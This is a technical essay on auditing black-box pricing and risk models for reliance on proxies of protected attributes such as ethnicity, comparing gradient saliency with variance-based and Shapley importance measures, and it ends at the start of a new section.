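# Detecting proxy reliance in black-box models: variable importance for correlated features compared with gradient saliency

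## What it means for a model to rely on a proxy

A predictive model can use a person's ethnicity without receiving it as an input. If an insurer deletes ethnicity from its data but keeps the postcode, and people of different ethnicities tend to live in different places, the resulting prices may still follow ethnicity quite closely. Ethnicity is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which a decision should not rest, and the postcode is a *proxy*, an input that carries information about the attribute and can stand in for it. A combination of inputs can also be a proxy, even if each looks harmless alone. The problem also arises with hazardous attributes such as toxicity. To look for proxy reliance, auditors use *importance scores*, numbers that express how much each variable matters to a model's output. Many such scores exist, and their results differ most when variables are correlated,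 which is also the condition that makes a proxy possible.

Motor insurance in the United Kingdom is an example. Insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, that they do not collect data on race or ethnicity or use it in pricing. In March 2022 the consumer charity Citizens Advice compared eight postcodes and reported that people in areas with a high proportion of people of colour paid at least £280 more for car insurance than people in mostly white areas. Crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not account for the gap. Everyone in such a postcode pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity. James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers replied, in The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium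 if all their other rating factors match.

FCA staff members Barakov, Barrett and colleagues then analysed 6.1 million policies in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. They did not know any policyholder's ethnicity, so they matched postcodes to census figures for areas of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 residents. In Luton, where 43% of residents come from minority ethnic backgrounds, the average premium was £627, and the unadjusted price difference was almost £300. After the analysts adjusted for expected claims costs, rural or urban location, age and policy features, £28 remained. They could not establish what the £28 consists of because they had neither the insurers' full algorithms nor the full set of risk factors. Reynolds, writing on the FCA's behalf in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, says the regulator does not know what explains the remaining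 difference and probably cannot know.

Expected claims cost is itself the output of an insurer's model, which takes area characteristics as inputs. If that model relies on location partly because location signals ethnicity, adjusting for expected cost hides that effect along with ordinary differences in risk. Barakov and colleagues compared expected with actual claims and found a broadly constant gap across most areas. This is some evidence that the expected costs are accurate, but it doesn't show how the insurers' models calculate them.

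### What an auditor has to work with

A *black box* is a model whose workings the auditor cannot inspect or follow, because it is proprietary or too complex. Auditors can do more with some black boxes than with others.

An auditor with the least access has only recorded predictions. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) studied COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They had the defendants' features and scores but could not run the algorithm. Such data allow an auditor to compare groups of real people, but do not show what score a given defendant would have received if one feature were changed.

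Free queries fill that gap by letting the auditor submit any input and read the output, for instance through a company's online programming interface. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents an audit for this setting that never retrains the model. But changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can describe people who do not exist, such as a defendant with the youngest age in the data and the largest number of prior arrests. Querying a model at such combinations is called *extrapolation*, and the output may mean little because nothing similar occurred in the training data.

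An auditor with access to gradients can also compute the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. *Gradient saliency* uses these derivatives as importance scores. It needs a differentiable model and usually some access to the model's internals, though closely spaced queries can approximate a derivative.

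The auditor still needs data on the protected attribute. If the model never receives ethnicity, for example, the auditor has to get each person's ethnicity from another source or use a substitute, as the FCA did with the census.

### Three questions

The question of whether a model "uses" ethnicity has at least three meanings, and the parties to the insurance dispute were answering different ones.

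*Functional reliance* on an input means that changing it while holding the other inputs fixed can change the output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the condition formally. For a function f(x, y), the input x is influential if there are values x₁, x₂ and y such that f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). Dalton's reply correctly denies functional reliance on ethnicity, but the same denial would be true of any model that doesn't take ethnicity as an input, including one built to discriminate by postcode.

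*Carried information* is the share of the output's variation that one can predict from a variable, whether or not the model receives that variable. The Citizens Advice finding is about carried information, since it concerns how prices differ between areas of different ethnic make-up. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, call prices "demographically unfair" when they depend statistically on the protected attribute. The amount of carried information depends on both the model and the population. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with an attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. A hiring tool sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta would pass or fail an audit depending on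 which population's data the auditor chose.

*Proxy use* means that the model weights an input partly because the input helps to infer the attribute. Lindholm and colleagues distinguish it from demographic unfairness and define it by how a price is produced. They show that a model fitted without the attribute may still infer it implicitly from the other inputs. Tschantz calls the same thing "capacity induced proxy use", where capacity is how accurately the proxy can recreate the attribute. Datta and colleagues define proxy use differently, as any computation inside the model that is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output, regardless of why the model contains it.

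In an example from Tschantz, these questions have different answers. A model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. Its output changes with the test result, so it relies functionally on the test. The allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, so race predicts the output to some degree. Yet the test is predictive because of its direct connection with the disease, and it would be odd to say that the model uses it to infer race.

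Datta and colleagues give further examples of a bank deciding on home loans in a segregated city. The bank may lend only in mostly white zip codes, using zip code in place of race. It may instead lend in two suburban zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly black, that together have no association with race. Or it may disguise a rule based on race by also offering loans to applicants who have shown little interest and will probably decline, until race and outcome are no longer associated.

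| Case | Output changes with the input alone | Race predicts the output | Model weights the input for what it reveals about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in mostly white zip codes only | yes | yes | yes |
| Loans in a racially mixed set of suburbs | yes | no | no |
| Racial rule disguised by offers to uninterested applicants | yes | no | yes |
| Genetic test for sickle cell anaemia | yes | yes | no |

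All four models rely functionally on the input, and together they cover every combination of answers to the other two questions. An auditor who has shown functional reliance on the postcode and measured how much information it carries about ethnicity therefore still does not know whether there is proxy use. The disguised rule led Datta and colleagues to give up on black-box associations and require the program's code. This is a serious limit, but someone would have to create such a rule deliberately to hide something, since fitting a model for accuracy would not ordinarily produce it.

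The reason for a model's weight on a feature can also matter in law. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that EU law on direct discrimination can cover algorithms whose criteria are inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, provided that the model can stand in for the characteristic and uses that capacity to someone's disadvantage. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the deployer can show that it is proportionately justified, but direct discrimination generally has no such defence.

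### Variance, conditional expectation and correlation

Measuring carried information uses three statistical quantities. The *variance* of a model's output, Var(f), is the average squared distance between the output and its mean; it is zero if everyone gets the same price. The *conditional expectation*, E[f|Z], is the average output among people who share a value of some variable Z. If Z is ethnicity, E[f|Z] is the average price in each ethnic group, which is also the guess at a person's price with the smallest average squared error, given only their ethnicity. The *conditional variance*, Var(f|Z), is the variance of the output among people with the same Z.

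The *law of total variance* connects them:

Var(f) = Var(E[f|Z]) + E[Var(f|Z)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the group averages, and the second is the average variance within groups. The identity holds because a person's difference from the overall mean is their difference from their group's average plus that average's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences from each group's average cancel out within the group.

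Suppose an insurer has four policyholders. Two in one group pay £400 and £500, and two in the other pay £600 and £700. The overall mean is £550 and the variance is 12,500. The group averages, £450 and £650, are each £100 from the mean, so the between-group variance is 10,000. Each person's price is £50 from their group average, so the within-group variance is 2,500. Group membership therefore predicts 10,000/12,500, or 80%, of the variation in price, and this ratio is the carried information. Lindholm and colleagues point out the weakness that the ratio is zero whenever the group averages are equal, even if the prices are distributed differently. For example, it would be zero if everybody in one group paid £550, while half of the other group paid £450 and half paid £650.

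*Correlation* measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If both variables are standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1), the correlation is the slope of the best line for predicting one from the other.

### The postcode example

We can compare the importance measures using a simple model with one input, X, a number that summarises the postcode. The model's score is f = X. The protected attribute D, ethnicity, is not an input. X and D are standardised and jointly Gaussian (each follows a bell curve, and any dependence between them is linear), with a correlation of 0.9, so E[D|X] = 0.9X. This means people one standard deviation above the mean on X have an average D of 0.9. Ethnicity is not a continuous quantity, but treating it as one keeps the arithmetic simple.

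The score relies functionally on X alone, although D also carries information about it. The set-up doesn't establish whether X acts as a proxy for D, because it doesn't specify the outcome that the score was meant to predict. Suppose the outcome is a claims cost Y, and dangerous roads in high-X areas cause the claims, so that Y = X + noise. The best prediction of Y from X is X. Now suppose instead that the area has no effect and that claims follow D, through some cause the insurer has not measured, with Y = D/0.9 + noise. The best prediction from X is then E[D|X]/0.9, which is again X. The two insurers arrive at the same model, so no query or derivative can distinguish them, but only the second model is accurate because of what the postcode reveals about D. If D were added as an input, the best prediction would still use only X in the first case but would use only D in the second.

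### Explaining a model and explaining the data

The two insurers differ in how features relate to outcomes, which we cannot learn by studying the fixed function f alone. Mase and colleagues stress how different studying f is from studying outcomes. We can compute f directly for any changed input, but we have to estimate the expected outcome E[Y|x] from real data. "Importance" can therefore mean that changing a variable would change the outcome, that removing it would make predictions less accurate, or that changing it would change the prediction. A model may rely heavily on a predictor that has no causal effect, and an audit of the model should still report that reliance.

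Tschantz makes a similar distinction for experiments. To test whether a model's use of the postcode produces a disparity, an experimenter blanks out the postcode in the data and runs the model without retraining it. Retraining without the postcode would test the learning algorithm instead, and the retrained model may recover the lost information from other inputs.

For a fixed model f, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes forcing a feature to take a value from observing that it has that value. Forcing breaks the correlations between features, which observing preserves. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls these approaches "true to the model" and "true to the data," respectively, and argues that the application should decide between them. The choice matters greatly for proxies because attributions that are "true to the model" credit only features the model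 uses, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. An attribute missing from the inputs therefore gets no credit, even if the inputs reveal it well. Observing D, however, changes what we expect X, and therefore the score, to be. The label "true to the data" is slightly misleading because the quantity being studied is still the model's output, not the outcome Y.

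Specialists disagree about whether forcing or observing is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend forcing for almost all purposes because observing confuses association with causation, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland, with risk management in mind, object that forcing evaluates the model at points where there is no data. Both objections are sound, but they concern different questions. *Null importance* (2026) therefore advises researchers to define what would make a feature irrelevant before they choose a method, and warns against benchmarking methods against one another unless they use the same definition.

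## How gradient saliency assigns credit when inputs are correlated

Gradient saliency measures functional reliance, one input and one case at a time. For a model f and a person with inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d), the score of input j is the partial derivative

g_j(x) = ∂f/∂x_j, evaluated at x.

A saliency score of 3 means the output rises by about 3 units for each unit increase in that input. In a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, the derivative with respect to x_j is the weight w_j for every person. In a non-linear model, the derivative differs from person to person, and analysts often average its absolute value over a dataset to get one score per input. The scores depend on units, since measuring income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies its score by a thousand.

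*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on the method, applied it to image classifiers and described the maps as highlighting areas of an image that are "discriminative with respect to the given class". A derivative can't establish this, because it depends only on the model f, and whether an area discriminates between classes depends on the data.

### Gradient times input, and integrated gradients

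*Gradient times input* multiplies the derivative with respect to each input by that input's value, x_j · ∂f/∂x_j. For a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models already inspect these products, so extending them to neural networks is natural.

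Both scores fail where the model is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so both scores are 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the case with a reference input x′, called the baseline, such as a black image or an average applicant. The analyst draws a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages the derivative along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input has moved:

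IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the flat example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The score is the average derivative, ½, times the change in the input, 2, which gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

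The result depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* works through f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each input scores ½. With baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only x₂ changes along the line from the baseline to the input. Each result is correct for its own baseline. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, however, the line from (0, 0) passes only through realistic inputs, while every point on the line from (1, 0) except the endpoint (1, 1) is a combination that never occurs. The formula doesn't account for this because it doesn't include the distribution of the data.

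### The postcode example

In the postcode example the score is f = X, and the attribute D has a correlation of 0.9 with X but is not an input. D has a gradient only if we treat f as a function of both X and D that ignores D. The gradient is then 1 for X and 0 for D. For a person with X = 2 and a baseline of 0, gradient times input and integrated gradients both give 2 for X and 0 for D.

The saliency scores don't depend on the correlation of 0.9. They would be the same if the correlation were 0, so that postcodes revealed nothing about ethnicity, or 1, so that postcodes revealed it exactly. But the model's average score among people with a given D is 0.9D, so D predicts 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the model's score.

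D scores zero by design. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms for attribution methods is that a variable scores zero if the function does not mathematically depend on it. This is sensible for debugging a network, but an auditor who reports a zero gradient for ethnicity has confirmed only that the ethnicity column is missing from the model's inputs.

The gradient for X is more useful because it can rule out X as a proxy. If a differentiable model's derivative with respect to X is zero everywhere, its output never changes with X, so X cannot be acting as a proxy. A non-zero gradient does not show whether X is acting as a proxy. The gradient was 1 for both insurers in the previous section, although one priced dangerous roads and the other priced ethnicity.

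### Near-duplicate inputs

Correlation also affects the scores of inputs that the model does receive. Suppose two standardised inputs, X₁ and X₂, have a correlation of 0.99, as two measures of deprivation for the same postcode might. Three models that output X₁, X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂ have gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), which look like three different pricing policies.

The three models make nearly the same predictions. The first two differ by X₁ − X₂, which has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02 and so a standard deviation of √0.02 ≈ 0.14, compared with about 1 for the predictions themselves. The third model equals X₁ + (X₁ − X₂), so it differs from X₁ by the same amount and from X₂ by twice as much.

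| Models compared | Typical difference in prediction | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.14 | 0.990 |
| X₁ and 2X₁ − X₂ | 0.14 | 0.990 |
| X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂ | 0.28 | 0.961 |

The models X₁, X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂ all have the form X₁ + k(X₁ − X₂), with k equal to 0, −1 and 1 respectively. Changing k moves weight from one input to the other but keeps the sum of the weights at 1. Training fits k by reducing the error, which barely depends on k. If Y = X₁ + noise, with a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1 + 0.02k², which is 1 for the true model and 1.02 for the other two.

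An analyst cannot reliably detect such a small difference with a sample of ordinary size. If the analyst fits this model by least squares to n cases, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(n(1 − 0.99²)), which is 0.71 for 100 cases. Fitted weights of (0.3, 0.7) and (1.7, −0.7) would both be about one standard error from the truth. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.10, so the data determine the total weight much more precisely than its division between the inputs. With 10,000 cases the standard error of each weight falls to 0.07. A large enough sample can therefore determine the division, but estimating each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs takes about fifty times as many cases.

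With less data, the split of weight between the correlated inputs depends largely on the training method. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest for an even split, so it pulls the model towards (½, ½). The lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and every split in between, so small chance variations in the sample can leave one input with all the weight. In a neural network, the random starting weights also affect the split.

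In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured how often this changes an explanation, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They worked mostly with SHAP, which averages how much the output changes as a feature's value is revealed, but the instability comes from the fitted models and so affects gradients too. In their credit example, annual income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. When a lender retrains the same model on the same data with 20 different random seeds, income can rank as the top driver in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the other half. The paper also proves a general impossibility result.

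The *Rashomon effect* is the existence of many equally accurate models that work differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites evidence that this also happens with language models. Versions trained with different settings had similar accuracy but gave substantially different explanations of the same inputs. The paper also cites a study in which explanations became more stable as the training data grew, as we would expect from the standard errors above.

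Gradient saliency can miss a model's reliance on a protected attribute through a proxy. Suppose X₁ is the protected attribute and X₂ is a close proxy for it. If a developer replaces the pricing model f = X₁ with f = X₂, the gradient with respect to X₁ drops from 1 to 0, even though almost everyone's price stays nearly the same.

A feature's gradient can even have the opposite sign from its association with the model's output. In the model 2X₁ − X₂, the gradient for X₂ is −1, but the average score rises with X₂ by 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98 per unit, because people with a high X₂ nearly always have a high X₁ too. The gradient describes what happens when X₂ rises while X₁ stays fixed. Among people with the same X₁, X₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a one-unit rise is a move of seven standard deviations, and practically nobody in the data is that far out. If the score were a price and X₂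 were the share of minority residents in an area, an auditor who read the gradient as a comparison of areas would report that residents pay less in areas with a higher minority share, when on average they pay more.

### Suppressor variables

When two inputs are near-duplicates, one can have a gradient of zero and still predict the output almost perfectly. An input can also have a large gradient even though it is unrelated to the signal the model has to recover. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use as their basic case a model that has to recover a signal s from two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise unrelated to s. The model can recover s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, which has the gradient (1, −1). Ignoring the sign, x₂ scores as much as x₁, although x₂ is only noise. Statisticians call an input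 like x₂ a *suppressor variable*, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients do not solve the problem. If s = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. With a baseline of zero, both methods give scores of 4 and −3. The noise inflates both scores and cancels only when we add them.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) explains why the weights behave like this. To cancel the noise, the weights must sum to zero when each is multiplied by the strength of the noise in its input. Here the noise enters both inputs equally, as (1, 1), so the weights must be in the proportion 1 to −1. If it entered the second input at half strength, as (1, ½), the weights would have to be in the proportion 1 to −2, even though the signal still reached only the first input. The direction of the gradient therefore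 depends largely on the noise. In the paper's terms, the gradient describes how the model extracts the signal, not where in the input the signal lies.

A suppressor is useful in combination with another input. Knowing only that x₂ = 3 gives no information about s, but if we also know that x₁ = 4, we can infer that s = 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) identifies this as *collider bias*, the association that appears between two unrelated causes when we hold their common effect fixed. Here s and d are the causes and x₁ is the common effect.

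A protected attribute can be a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood marker that indicates a disease. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that receives the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. The gradient for sex is then large, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

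An auditor could make a worse mistake by deleting sex from the inputs. Suppose sex is the noise d, and s and d each have a variance of 1. With both inputs, the output is s, and sex predicts none of its variance. With x₁ alone, the best linear prediction is x₁/2 = (s + d)/2, and sex predicts half of its variance. Deleting sex would reduce its gradient to zero, but the diagnoses would start to depend on it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute may be using what the attribute reveals about work performance, or removing the attribute's influence from other inputs.

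The examples so far show how little a gradient reveals about carried information:

| Model | Variable | Gradient | Share of the output's variance it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, f = X | X | 1 | 100% |
| Postcode, f = X | D, not an input | 0 | 81% |
| Near-duplicates, f = 2X₁ − X₂ | X₁ | 2 | 98% |
| Near-duplicates, f = 2X₁ − X₂ | X₂ | −1 | 92% |
| Suppressor, f = x₁ − x₂ | x₁ | 1 | 50% |
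| Suppressor, f = x₁ − x₂ | x₂ | −1 | 0% |

### Theory and an experiment with known answers

Perfect cancellation is a special case. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general one ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The target y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first input is y plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second input is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have correlation c. The best guess at the noise in x₁, given x₂, is c(s₁/s₂)x₂, and the most accurate classifier subtracts it. Its weights are therefore in the proportion

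w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −c·s₁/s₂

The suppressor, x₂, gets a non-zero gradient whenever c is not zero. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which are among the settings plotted in the paper, the weights scaled to unit length are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor therefore scores slightly higher than x₁, even though x₁ has all the information about y and the suppressor has none. The paper notes that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of x₁ in magnitude. This is partly due to the choice of units, since x₂ needs a larger weight if it has a smaller spread. If we standardise both inputs, the suppressor's weight in this problem is always smaller in magnitude than that of x₁, but it still isn't zero.

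The paper also derives the scores that other methods produce for the same classifier. Its formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which do not follow from the definition. The derivative of a linear model is constant, so the score should be w₂(x₂ − x′₂). This score is also non-zero unless x₂ equals its baseline, so the paper's conclusion still holds. SHAP gives the suppressor, x₂, a non-zero score too, even in the version that accounts for the correlation between inputs. This is because SHAP's average includes the case where x₁ is already known, and in that case x₂ changes the expected output.

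The companion experiment, in *Scrutinizing XAI*, used artificial images so that the important pixels were known in advance. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal, which determined the class, appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. Only pixels containing signal counted as important, so any importance assigned to the right half was an error. The team trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset, at five signal strengths. At the highest, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

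Each explanation's score was its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A second measure was the fraction of the highest-scoring pixels that contained signal. Missing important pixels barely lowers this second score, which is fair because a model need not use all of them. The two measures ranked the methods similarly.

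| Method | What it computes | Suppressor's score in theory | Result in the experiment at high signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivative of the output | non-zero | third in the comparison on single images |
| LIME | weights of a linear model fitted around one case | non-zero | AUROC about 0.6 |
| Permutation importance | increase in error after shuffling one input | non-zero | AUROC about 0.6 |
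| SHAP | average change in expected output as an input is revealed | non-zero | moderate |
| Pattern | covariance of an input with the output | zero | near perfect |
| FIRM | spread of the average output across values of one input | zero | near perfect |

The successful methods use the correlations in the data. Pattern, for example, multiplies the gradient of a linear model by the covariances of the inputs. The gradient alone gave substantial importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. Yet in the comparison of neural-network methods on single images, it ranked just behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two relatives of Pattern. A method can evidently give suppressors some credit and still rank many signal pixels above them. Permutation importance and one family of methods that pass scores back through the network did worse in one respect, because they gave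 the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor.

In a harder version of the experiment, the signal appeared only where the distractor covered it, so the classifier had to rely more on the suppressor pixels. The methods that credit suppressors did markedly worse on the second measure in this version. These results are for linear models and Gaussian noise, and Wilming and colleagues do not claim that the numbers hold elsewhere.

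Gjølbye and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in nonlinear models. In their example, a classifier must predict the sign of the product of two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, from the inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and the gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so x₃ gets the largest score even though it contains only noise.

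### Is the gradient wrong?

The common claim that the gradient "misattributes" importance to suppressors depends on how importance is defined. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a requirement for methods, the *statistical association property*, under which every non-zero score must indicate such an association. The gradient does not meet this requirement.

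Their main argument is that people use explanations to infer associations that the method does not guarantee. A doctor who sees that a model relies on sneezing to diagnose flu will take sneezing to be a sign of flu, and researchers will treat a highlighted brain region as a correlate of the disease. They also object to extrapolation. Because x₁ and x₂ share the same noise, changing one at a time reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use.

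The reply is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Sundararajan and colleagues aim to understand the network's input-output behaviour, and a score of zero for x₂ would be false by that standard. If x₂ came from a sensor that broke and returned 0, the output would change from s to s + d, and an engineer who had seen a score of zero for x₂ would not know to check that sensor. Wilming and colleagues accept that a measure of influence may be useful for debugging, but consider it insufficient without the distribution of the data. Gjølbye and colleagues want to remove suppressors from explanations, but they still compare the inputs with the model's output instead of the true label, arguing that using the label would explain the task and not the model.

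The critics' definition is also flawed, because features can matter jointly without being individually associated with the target. *cc-Shapley* makes this objection, and the example of the two signals illustrates it. The sign of s₁s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of s₁, so x₁ alone is unrelated to the target, and so is x₂. Under this definition, none of the three inputs is important, even though together they determine the target. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear problems need a better definition.

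The experiment cannot settle the dispute, because its scoring is based on the critics' definition. The classifiers did use the distractor pixels, but the scoring penalized a method for accurately showing this. On the evidence from these simple models, the gradient is correct about functional reliance and wrong only when read as a measure of association. There is further doubt about gradients in large image models, because *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that integrated gradients highlight a watermark whether or not it was informative in training.

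The critics' definition also uses the wrong association for detecting proxies. It counts an input as important if the input is related to the target, but an auditor needs to know whether the input is related to the protected attribute. In the postcode example, X is associated with claims for both insurers, so it counts as important for both, regardless of its association with ethnicity.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that pass both a test of association and a test of influence on the model. An auditor could adapt this by flagging every input that has a non-zero gradient and is associated with the attribute. This test would correctly flag the postcode. However, it would wrongly flag the patient's sex in the diagnostic model, whose output is independent of sex, and it would miss a pair of inputs that reveal the attribute only in combination. Both errors occur because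 the test checks each input separately, while proxy reliance depends on how the attribute relates to the output the model computes from all the inputs.

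## Variance-based indices and Shapley effects for dependent inputs

Variance-based indices directly measure how an attribute relates to a model's output. They come from *sensitivity analysis*, in which engineers study how uncertain inputs contribute to variation in the output of a computer simulation. For example, *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Prieur, 2021) examines how the volume of released snow and other inputs affect the speed and depth of simulated avalanches. The same calculations work for a pricing model if we treat policyholders' characteristics as the uncertain inputs.

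### Independent inputs

The two basic measures are the *Sobol' indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Their meaning is clearest when the inputs are independent. We can split any model with two independent inputs into four parts:

f(X₁, X₂) = f₀ + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₁₂(X₁, X₂)

Here f₀ is the mean output. The term f₁ = E[f|X₁] − f₀ is the difference between the average output at a given X₁ and the overall mean, and f₂ is defined the same way for X₂. The remainder, f₁₂, is the *interaction*, which depends on the combination of the two inputs.

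Independence makes these parts uncorrelated. Since X₁ reveals nothing about X₂, the average of f₂ is zero at every value of X₁, so the product f₁f₂ also averages to zero. The interaction likewise averages to zero at every value of X₁ and at every value of X₂. All the cross terms therefore vanish when we calculate the variance:

Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + Var(f₁₂)

The *first-order index* of X₁ is Var(f₁)/Var(f), which equals Var(E[f|X₁])/Var(f), the ratio that measures carried information. The *total index* also includes the interaction and is (Var(f₁) + Var(f₁₂))/Var(f). If we know X₂ but not X₁, f₁ and f₁₂ are the parts that remain unknown, so the total index also equals E[Var(f|X₂)]/Var(f). With more than two inputs, we compute the total index by conditioning on every input except X₁.

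Suppose f = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, where the inputs are independent and standardised. Each of the three terms has a variance of 1, so each accounts for a third of the total variance. Both inputs have a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. With independent inputs, the first-order index cannot exceed the total index, because the total index includes it.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, also interpret the total index as the squared error of the best approximation of the model that leaves the variable out, divided by the variance of the model's output. This interpretation remains valid when the inputs are correlated.

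### What dependence breaks

We can still calculate both indices for correlated inputs, but they no longer measure separate parts of the variance. Take f = X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are standardised and jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. The mean of X₂ given X₁ is ρX₁, so E[f|X₁] = (1 + ρ)X₁. The variance of f is 2 + 2ρ, so each first-order index is (1 + ρ)²/(2 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2. The variance of f given X₂ is 1 − ρ², so each total index is (1 − ρ²)/(2 + 2ρ) = (1 − ρ)/2.

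| Correlation | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the first-order indices add up to 1.9 because both count the variation that the inputs share. The total indices are small because each input largely predicts the other. The original decomposition also produces a spurious interaction. Subtracting f₁ and f₂ from f leaves −ρ(X₁ + X₂), although the model only adds its inputs. If we measure each part by its covariance with the output, as Hart and Gremaud do to illustrate the problem, the shares are 0.95, 0.95 and −0.9. They add up to 1, but a negative share of variance has no clear meaning.

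Small total indices can also be misleading. Both inputs have a total index of 0.05, so an analyst might drop both, but the total index of the pair is 1. This can't happen with independent inputs, because the total index of a group is then at most the sum of its members' total indices. Hart and Gremaud explain that removing one of two dependent variables causes little error because the other approximates its influence, whereas removing both causes a large error. A low total index is therefore not enough for an auditor to clear a proxy, since the model may have a near-duplicate of it.

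In the postcode example, where f = X and D has a correlation of 0.9 with X, the first-order indices are 1 for X and 0.81 for D. The total index of D is 0 because X alone determines the score. The total index of X is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, the variance of X among people with the same D. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give a general interpretation of D's combination of a zero total index and a positive first-order index. The zero total index means that we can write the output as a function of the other variables alone. The positive first-order index then means that the variable must be related to those others.

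One simple fix is to group correlated variables so that the groups are independent of one another, then calculate an index for each group. But an auditor who grouped X with D would get an index of 1, whatever their correlation.

### A decomposition with covariance terms

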